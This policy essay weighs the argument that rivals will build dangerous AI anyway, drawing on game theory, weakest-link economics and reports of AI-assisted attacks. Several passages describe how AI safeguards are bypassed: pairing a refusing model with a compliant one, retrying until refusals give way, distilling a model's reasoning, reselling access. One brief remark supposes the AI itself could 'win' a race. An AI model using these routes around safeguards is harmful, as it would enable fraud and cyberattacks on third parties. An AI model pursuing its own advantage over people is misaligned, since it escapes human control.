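# Preventing malicious use of AI when rivals will build what one developer withholds

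## What is the argument that someone else will build it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often defend a risky step by arguing that if they don't take it, a competitor will, and the danger will arrive anyway. This argument comes up constantly in debates about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, cyberattack or weapons development. Suppose a developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) finds that its newest model is unusually good at spotting security flaws in software, an ability that would help both defenders repairing those flaws and attackers trying to break in. The developer expects a rival to have an equally good model within months. The developer could sell access to everyone, admit a few trusted customers, or withhold the model. Anthropic, a leading developer, had such a model in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy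 on the AI Exponential*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

The case for selling access to everyone goes like this:

1. Rivals will build a model with the same capability, whatever this developer does.
2. Malicious users will therefore get the capability anyway, so holding back prevents no misuse.
3. Holding back costs the developer money, influence over how others build AI, or the means to do safety research.
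4. The developer should therefore go ahead.

The first three lines are factual claims, and evidence could overturn any of them. The last is a moral conclusion, and it depends on a usually unstated moral premise that nobody has to give up something worthwhile when doing so would prevent no harm. Many people would accept that premise in ordinary business but reject it when the customer is a burglar. The claim about what is lost by withholding also has a moral side, because it matters who bears the loss. Lost revenue falls on shareholders, but lost safety research might affect everyone, so an appeal to it is much harder to dismiss.

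Holding back may still prevent some misuse even if rivals will build the model. If a rival's model arrives six months later, software makers have those six months to repair flaws. The rival might also guard its model well, or sell only to customers it knows. Saying that rivals will build the model "whatever this developer does" is also a strong claim, since a rival might slow down if the leader did. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes how a leading company could find out whether rivals would follow. It would stop its own work on more capable models and move the staff to products and to alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). If nobody followed, it would resume training, having lost some time.

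### Malicious users, models and safeguards

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an early, broad survey of the subject, written after a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. It counts as malicious use any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Malicious users therefore range from a lone fraudster writing to strangers for money, through organised criminals and terrorist groups, to states that spy on their own citizens or spread propaganda. AI may give the lone fraudster an ability he never had, whereas it mostly lets a state, which already employs skilled hackers, do more and work faster.

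Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker often poses as someone the victim knows. It normally takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to choose a worthwhile target, find out who that person's friends and colleagues are, and write a message that sounds like one of them. Once software does part of that work, more people can attempt the fraud, perhaps without speaking the victim's language, and more people become worth targeting. Brundage and colleagues were forecasting about five years ahead, not measuring crime, but their reasoning applies to any attack that takes less work with a model's help.

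They also doubted that researchers could simply refuse to make anything dangerous, since a program that checks software for flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If the developer in the opening example withholds its model, defenders go without it too.

A developer's control over its users depends on how it offers the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, close an account, correct a weakness or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor or recall it.

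Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use separate programs, called filters, to scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Identity checks limit the most sensitive abilities to customers the developer has vetted. Developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests and suspend the accounts behind them. Security against theft keeps outsiders from copying the model's parameters, which would let them run it as freely as an open-weight model. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded model, and whoever downloads it can often remove them with further training.

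### Building, releasing and relaxing safeguards

Developers can use the argument to justify building a system, releasing it, or relaxing its safeguards, and each use requires a different belief about rivals. To justify building, a developer need only believe that rivals will train an equally capable model. To justify release, it must also expect a rival to release that model, since a model kept in-house gives fraudsters nothing. To justify dropping a filter that annoys paying customers, it must believe that malicious users can get equal help from a less guarded model and would switch to it. Even if many companies could train such a model, very few might sell it without a filter.

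What a developer loses by holding back varies just as much. If it does not build the model, it loses both the model and any safety research the model would have made possible. If it builds the model but does not release it, it keeps the research but loses the sales. If it releases the model with strong safeguards, it loses only the customers the safeguards put off and the money spent running them. Pointing to these losses is therefore most persuasive as an argument for building the model and usually least persuasive as an argument for dropping safeguards.

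Before they announced OpenAI, its founders distinguished between building a technology and releasing it. In emails that OpenAI has published, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, but he named no such condition for building it.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) disputes a plan from the autumn of 2026 that further separates the decision to build from the decision to release. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep this plan open and rejects SURA, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under the plan, safety-minded companies build as fast as they can to gain lead time, the interval between one developer having a capability and others having it. They use that time to make the system safer, and release it at the last possible moment before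 less careful companies overtake them. The expectation that others will build it is then a reason both to build at once and to release late.

### "It makes no difference" and "better us than them"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies many current AI systems, told an interviewer in 2023 that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Hinton was claiming to be completely replaceable, meaning that someone else would have done the same thing and so his own part made no difference.

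Musk reasoned in much the same way in June 2025, when he explained that he had stopped holding back on AI because it was "happening whether I do it or not" and he would rather take part than watch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and applies the same reasoning to a single employee. A researcher at OpenAI who fears the technology can tell himself that OpenAI would carry on without him and Google would carry on without OpenAI, but he gets the salary only if he stays. Each researcher may be right that his own effect is small, even though together they build the technology they fear.

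*Making Sense of the Death Race* attributes the industry's behaviour less to this reasoning than to over-optimism and a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risk. It also treats the now common claim that China will build the technology first as a late addition, since people did not say that when OpenAI began. That seems right about China, but the general argument seems to be older. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could almost certainly not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

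Altman's email is an early example of the "better us than them" argument. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the argument very plainly. It describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better for safety-focused developers to be among those with the most capable models than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. Amodei (2026) applies the argument to geopolitics in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a decision not to build deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

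People often treat these two defences as one, but their strong versions contradict each other. A company that argues it makes no difference who builds a system cannot also argue "better us than them", because that is true only if a careful company makes a difference.

"Better us than them" also requires that the company be more careful than the ones it hopes to stay ahead of, and that its presence not speed everyone up so much that the gain disappears. Buterin is uneasy about the first condition. He finds Alexander's plan wiser in tone than the openly domineering talk of some technology entrepreneurs, but functionally almost the same, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys accelerate to arrive before the bad guys. Amodei (2026) himself concedes a good deal on the second condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull the others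 towards better practice with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei nevertheless thinks one company's practices can strongly influence its rivals. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, which is a reason to give it less weight. But if it is even partly true, what one developer does affects how its rivals behave. Amodei can still maintain that rivals will build powerful AI regardless, because whether they build it is a separate question from how carefully they guard it. How carefully they guard it may matter more for preventing misuse.

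The same defence does little to justify weaker safeguards. A company that justifies its place at the frontier by its caution weakens that justification with each precaution it drops. It can answer that a small concession keeps it competitive, but it could say the same of each later concession, and it is hard to see where it would stop.

The argument has lost some support among the people best placed to use it. In September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within days, Connor Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Two months later, Amodei argued that developers must slow down but still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

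### How misuse differs from accidents

Early work on misuse set aside competition between developers. Brundage and colleagues left a "race to the bottom" on safety outside the scope of their survey, though they called such threats real and urgent. A year later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described responsible development as a collective-action problem in which all developers would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum then reviewed the growing literature on such problems in AI. Their summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* names government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community as the main types of solution. The idea reached a wider public in 2023, after thousands of researchers and technology leaders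 signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. The philosopher Tim Juvshik pointed out in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* that a company that ignored such a pause would get ahead and still benefit from the safer development that the others' restraint made possible.

Competition can make every kind of AI risk worse, but misuse differs from accidents because malicious users can choose which model to use. An accident happens when a system doesn't work as its makers or users intended, as when a self-driving car fails to notice a pedestrian. If one carmaker takes more care, its own cars hit fewer people, however careless other carmakers are. But if one model refuses to help a fraudster, he can try others, and he will tend to settle on whichever is easiest to use for his purpose.

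Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. This is true of any one system, but an attacker needs only one that is capable enough and poorly guarded. Switching to it from a well-guarded system, known as substitution, can cancel the benefit of the careful developer's safeguards. How much of that benefit remains depends on how much less capable the easiest alternative is than the guarded model, and on how much more effort or money it takes to use.

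## Why can one weakly protected model undo the safeguards on the others?

A malicious user starts with a task, such as breaking into a company's network, and can ignore any model that isn't good enough for it. He compares the rest on the price of running the model, the time it takes to get past the safeguards, the hardware and skill he needs, and the risk that the developer notices him and tells the police, then uses whichever is easiest and least risky to misuse overall.

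Suppose three models are capable enough for an attacker's purpose, and misusing them would cost him $500, $800 and $5,000. If the developer of the $5,000 model doubles that cost by watching its accounts more closely, the attacker still pays $500. If the developer of the $500 model brings its safeguards up to the standard of the best, the attacker switches to the next cheapest model and pays $800. No developer can raise the attacker's cost above the cost of misusing the cheapest capable model that belongs to someone else.

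Whether a weakly protected model can replace a safeguarded one depends on the task. Lawfare, a law and security publication, described an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model, was competitive with the best American models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker could have switched to it for routine work with little loss, but would have been less able to find new flaws. More models become good enough over time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking ability by about half a year.

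The least guarded model may also be the cheapest, for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the prices of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker on a budget might choose DeepSeek's model even if Claude had no safeguards.

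### The weakest-link problem

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, something a whole community shares, is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules often fit better. Under his weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets, X, equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). If each family on a low island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built. Protection against AI misuse works in much the same way when malicious users can switch freely between models, because they can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

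Hirshleifer showed that people's contributions fall short by less under this rule than when they are simply added together, and he used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. A family that skimps on the wall floods its own house too. His fairly hopeful conclusion probably doesn't extend to AI developers, because a developer that skimps on safeguards saves money while strangers suffer most of the harm.

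The problem also grows with the number of developers. Suppose several developers each have a model capable of some dangerous task, and each one's safeguards have a 0.9 probability of holding against a determined attacker, independently of the others. The probability that they all hold is 0.59 for five developers (0.9⁵) and 0.35 for ten (0.9¹⁰). With ten developers, the attacker therefore has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one way in. Making one developer's safeguards perfect raises the probability that all ten hold only from 0.35 to 0.39, while improving all ten from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it to 0.90.

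Even a 0.9 chance that an attacker never gets what he needs from a given model seems optimistic. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that when Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models for help in preparing terrorist activity, almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. Neither figure measures exactly what the 0.9 does, but if the true probability were 0.5, all ten developers' safeguards would hold only about once in a thousand times.

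The assumption of independence is also wrong, and the error can go either way. Developers build similar models by similar methods, so a trick that defeats one may defeat several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that models' failures are correlated, and notes that attackers have refined tricks on open-weight models before using them on closed ones. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats every developer's safeguards at once, and that otherwise each developer's safeguards hold independently with probability 0.947. The overall probability that any one developer's safeguards hold is then still 0.9.

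| Capable models | All safeguards hold, independent failures | All safeguards hold, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If all the failures coincided, the probability that an attacker finds no way in would stay at 0.9 however many developers there were. Correlation therefore makes this outcome more likely. But when safeguards do fail, they fail everywhere, so the attacker can use the most capable model instead of the most careless developer's. With ten independent developers, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion, but with the shared flaw it is at least one in twenty.

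Competition could instead make developers' safeguards lapse at different times. A developer might relax its safeguards because its rivals are strict, hoping to win the customers they turn away. In the extreme case, each of ten developers is lax a tenth of the time and no two are lax at once, so a lax model is always on the market.

### How a capability reaches outsiders

A capability first developed by a careful company can reach malicious users by several routes. Another company may develop it independently and choose its own safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. A developer may also publish its model's parameters, or a thief, perhaps an employee, may copy those of a closed model.

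A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The rival gets some of the better model's ability and decides for itself what safeguards to add. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a recent case. Operators whose activity dated back to early July had been extracting the private reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while they work through a task. They did this by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

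Finally, a reseller can open accounts with a developer and sell access to people the developer would turn away. The model's refusals and filters still work on resold access, but identity checks don't, because the developer has checked the account holder rather than the person using the model. Banning an account is also less effective if the reseller has others to offer.

Holding back closes some of these routes but not all. If a developer trains a model and keeps it in-house, rivals have no answers to train on and resellers have nothing to sell, though a thief could still take the model. Never training the model prevents theft too. Independent development by rivals is the only route largely outside the developer's control. So when a developer predicts that rivals will soon match its model whatever it does, its own release may be what lets them catch up.

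A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its parameters, because people who have downloaded it can pass on copies, and deleting the original download doesn't delete those. The developer can publish a safer version, but a fraudster has no reason to install it. The only safeguards that come with the copies are the model's trained refusals, which may be weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get around the refusals.

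On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their findings on another Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, the safeguards failed to stop the model from assisting with offensive hacking, and the open-weight release followed on 30 July. Until then the developer could have corrected the weakness for every user at once, but after the release a correction could reach only the people who chose to install it.

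Open-weight models also appeal to honest users, such as hospitals and laboratories that build on them, partly because the supplier can't alter the models or take them away.

### When a guarded model still prevents misuse

So far the attacker has known every model on the market and moved between them freely. Real ones may not. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked when a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to misuse. Even if the two models are equally capable, they concluded, three conditions would have to hold:

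- Malicious users know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues questioned whether malicious users would know about the riskier model. Its maker may not have published what it can do, and an attacker may instead try a better-known model that helps him less. They wrote that switching is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard, because the attacker may need computing power and the skill to set it up. That obstacle is shrinking, since some companies will host an open-weight model for anyone who pays. It would hardly hinder a professional gang, but it might stop a man who wants to threaten his former wife.

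Attackers can probably gain from combining models, because many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. An attacker can give the first to a strong, guarded model and the second to a weak, compliant one. Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 examples in which the aim was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, nearly always refused and never succeeded on its own. Llama 2 70B, a freely downloadable model, usually wasn't capable enough and succeeded in at most about 3% of cases. Using the two models together raised the success rate to 43%.

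That pair's jump from 3% to 43% was the largest gain. Another downloadable model, Mixtral, scored 25% alone and 31% with Opus. The models are also old, and AI systems wrote the programming questions and graded the results. Even so, grading errors can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

The experiment can support either side of the argument about withholding models. Opus alone never produced a working program with the flaw in it, but the misuse happened anyway, which counts against trying to stop misuse by training one model to refuse. However, the weak model alone was nearly useless for the task, so Opus supplied a capability that malicious users supposedly already had. If Anthropic had kept Opus in-house, this combination would have been impossible, and an attacker would have needed another strong model to do the hard part.

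How far an unguarded model undoes the safeguards on others depends on how many blocked misusers switch to it. In a made-up example, 1,000 would-be misusers first try the same popular model, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. Another model is equally capable and stops nobody. Of the 900, 600 switch to it, while the other 300 never hear of it, can't get it working or lose interest. In all, 700 people succeed. If the popular model dropped its safeguards, all 1,000 would. Its safeguards therefore prevent 300 cases of misuse, even with an unguarded alternative available.

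Safeguards prevent N × s × (1 − w) cases of misuse, where N is the number of would-be misusers, s is the share the safeguards stop, and w is the share of those stopped who switch to a weakly protected model. If the safeguards stopped 900 people and 95% of them switched, they would still prevent 45 cases. They would prevent nothing only if everyone switched, as the weakest-link rule assumes.

Safeguards prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the cases, though, because the people who give up are probably the least dangerous. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are professionals, each of whom does 100 times as much harm as an amateur, and all 20 succeed anyway. If the amateurs behave as before, the safeguards still prevent 294 cases, but only about a tenth of the total harm. Safeguards on a popular model therefore help most against harms that many unskilled people attempt, such as harassment and simple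 fraud, and less against a small, skilled group. But where a single success could kill thousands, preventing even a few dozen attempts might justify the safeguards.

### What attackers use

Nobody has good figures on how malicious users choose between models, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used and each developer sees mainly its own customers.

The best recent evidence for substitution comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose officials reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers had paired automated tools designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets other software send requests to a hosted model.) The attacks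 were quick, persistent and inexpensive.

The attackers didn't need the most advanced models for this. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The tools made the search for weaknesses faster, more thorough and cheaper. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that hand decisions over to AI, told a conference that these groups could manage with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI system found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

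This fits the theory of substitution, but it doesn't prove that safeguards on other models drove the attackers to open ones. They may have chosen open models for the price, and the NCSC didn't estimate how many used each kind of model. The existence of resellers suggests that some attackers haven't switched at all. Buyers have little reason to pay a criminal for access to a model that anyone can download, so they presumably want something that the open models don't offer.

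Developers' own reports confirm that many malicious users stay with guarded models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers and others used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Claude Fable or Mythos-class model, the company's most capable kinds, and that was a case of illicit distillation. The stronger models may have been better protected, the attackers may not have needed them, or Anthropic may have failed to spot the attackers who used them. The company chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so they don't show what share of attackers prefer Claude.

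States that could easily switch to other models have kept using ChatGPT for propaganda. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which was producing comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). In August it described accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel while hiding the community's Russian operators (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). In October it exposed further Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

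These operators almost certainly knew about open-weight models, many of which write good social media comments. They seem to have stayed with OpenAI for convenience or quality, and because the worst they expected was to lose an account. OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop them from getting some work done before they were caught. But because they used a hosted model, the company could find their accounts, close them and publish what they had been doing.

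The opposite case, a popular service with weak safeguards, arose in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. Free image models could already do something similar, and Jones and colleagues had used one in 2024 to add nudity to pictures. Grok's weak safeguards still added to the problem because Grok put the ability inside X, a social network where people were already looking at each other's photographs, and many of those who used it had probably never installed an image model.

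## What kind of collective-action problem do developers face?

Suppose two developers, A and B, could each sell a model that helps attackers break into computer networks. If only one releases its model, it earns 5, in units of $100 million. If both do, they split the market and earn 3 each. A company that holds back its model earns nothing. Misuse costs each company h once either model is out, because attackers break into the companies' own systems, customers lose faith in AI, and governments impose burdensome rules on the whole industry. The cost is the same whether one model is out or both, since an attacker needs only one.

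If B releases, A's payoff is 3 − h if it also releases and −h if it holds back. Holding back therefore lowers A's payoff by 3 and prevents no misuse, however large h is. This is the "someone else will build it" argument, and the calculation is correct if A is right that B will release. But h determines whether A would release if B held back, and whether both would be better off if neither released.

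In the tables below, each cell gives A's result and then B's. Here misuse costs each company 1:

| h = 1 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both prefer the 2 each they get when both release to the nothing they get when both withhold. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it holds for any h below 3. A and B are content with the outcome, but the people whose data the attackers steal had no say in it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. A and B won't agree to hold back, because neither wants to, so someone else has to make them pay for the harm. A fine, for instance, would have to exceed 4 here to make a company hold back whatever its rival did. Askell and colleagues give a real example in facial recognition. They argue that safeguards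 against misuse may not be worth their cost to a company that nobody can hold liable, and note that Microsoft asked for regulation requiring companies to invest in such measures.

Now let misuse cost each company 4:

| h = 4 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| A releases | 1, −4 | −1, −1 |

Releasing is still better whatever the other company does, but now both end up losing 1 when they could have lost nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any h between 3 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Flood and Dresher had colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and that Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. A and B now have a reason to make an agreement, but a bare promise won't hold, because whoever breaks it gains 1. They need a way to detect a breach and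 a penalty greater than 1 for it. If they expect to release many models, the threat of retaliation next time may be a large enough penalty.

Finally, let misuse cost each company 6:

| h = 6 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −6 | −3, −3 |

Above 5, neither company wants to be the only one to release. But if A expects B to release, A will release too, because it then loses 3 instead of 6. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A and B need good evidence about each other's plans, for example from inspections, rather than a penalty.

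People in the industry usually describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that employees of several leading companies had signed a petition saying that no company could slow down alone. Whether misuse is a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the kind of misuse. Fraud and harassment mostly hurt strangers, so h is small and developers are in a deadlock. A biological attack could kill a developer's own staff and customers and end its business, so even a 1% chance of a loss of 600 gives an h of 6. Nobody has measured h for any of these. The game may also depend on what the developers are deciding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but this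 classification is not a finding about how companies behave.

The example also assumes that a second release adds no harm. If it added more than 3 to A's own losses, A should hold back even after B had released.

### When developers judge the danger differently

In the tables, A and B agree about h. Suppose instead that A estimates it at 6 and B at 1. B will release no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, will release too. One developer who thinks the danger is small can therefore lead all the others to release, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them thinks this.

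Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a collective-action problem can arise even if nobody is selfish. Suppose n developers want only what is best for the world, and each could release a model that would do more harm than good. Each judges the evidence independently, with probability p of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The probability that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the probability of release is 23% with five developers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

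The mistake need not be stupid. In one of their examples, the true value of going ahead is −1, and each developer's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and with only four developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Real developers differ from these hypothetical ones in ways that both raise and lower the probability of release. They read the same research, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which makes the number of developers matter less. But they also stand to make money from release, which if anything makes them more likely to judge it safe.

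Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each should require a higher estimated benefit before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. In their worked example, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, two developers should each act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. A developer about to release something that several rivals have kept in-house should consider what those rivals might have noticed that it missed.

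One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that lone action is a problem. If a release would do good and most developers are too cautious, the public benefits when one developer releases anyway. Bostrom and colleagues agree about that case. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when everyone must consent, because one developer that underestimates the dangers can prevent a joint decision to hold back. For misuse, the case for caution is strongest when a mistake is permanent. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

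### What makes cooperation more likely

In the assurance game, A has to decide how sure of B is sure enough. Askell and colleagues give a general condition. Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B holds back. A should hold back if

q·a + (1 − q)·b > q·c + (1 − q)·d,

where a is A's result if both hold back, b if A alone holds back, c if A alone releases, and d if both release. With h at 6, these are 0, −6, −1 and −3, and A should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure of B. With h at 8, 50% is enough. With h at 4, even certainty isn't enough, which is why trust alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

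Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation, one from each term in the condition. The table applies them to misuse, starting from h = 6. It shows the confidence A would need if the relevant payoff moved by 1 in the direction that favours cooperation.

| Factor | Example for misuse | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A has evidence that B tests its models and keeps dangerous ones in-house | Still 75%, but A is more likely to have it |
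| Shared upside | Honest customers buy more when AI-assisted crime is rare | 60% |
| Low exposure | A's customers stay with it while it holds back alone | 67% |
| Low advantage | Buyers avoid a company that released a dangerous model alone | 60% |
| Shared downside | If both release, governments are likelier to ban the product | 67% |

These factors may explain why some other industries that reward speed don't cut corners on safety. A drug company also gains by being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason it doesn't cut corners is that regulation, liability and customers make it bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. They add that being first may matter less in AI than people assume, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, a developer gains less by releasing alone than the 5 in the example.

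Their analysis treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that each company makes knowingly and that others can observe. This describes safeguards against misuse poorly, because a company can weaken a filter gradually or release a model without realising what attackers could do with it. In either case, its rivals may be unable to tell whether it acted in bad faith.

### How the expectation fulfils itself

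Both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. Suppose h is 6, and A and B are each 80% sure that the other will hold back. Both hold back, and both grow surer. Then a rumour that B is preparing a release lowers A's confidence to 70%, so A releases. B follows to limit its losses, and each now has reason to distrust the other, even though B may never have planned a release. Afterwards A can truthfully say that B released the same kind of model within weeks, and nobody can tell from the outcome that the releases were avoidable.

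The assurance game is the only one of the three in which A and B might both release just because each expects the other to. In a deadlock or a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each would release whatever it expected of the other. So when a developer says that its rivals will release regardless, it matters whether they would still release if they were sure that it would hold back, and the developer can only guess at this unless it has asked them.

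Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but thought the discovery so dangerous that he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he reasoned that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated how close the Germans were to a weapon. Developers who watch a rival publish impressive research can easily make the same mistake.

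### Is AI development an arms race?

Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons without either gaining an advantage, but neither dares to stop because either could in principle get ahead and win. With advanced AI, she wrote, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a competitor can lose by hurrying. She compared the situation instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks he had better sprint because someone else might, and he would do it more carefully.

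Grace wrote that the right move depends on factors including how much a slower pace improves safety, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. She also distinguished the racers' interests from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to the public, though it matters a lot to the companies' researchers and investors. Talk of an arms race reinforces the idea that those people must pursue their own interests.

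The usual reply is that coming second would be a disaster. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes a well-known statement of this view by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that "the free world’s very survival will be at stake". If he is right, Bob reaching the far shore is as bad as falling through the ice.

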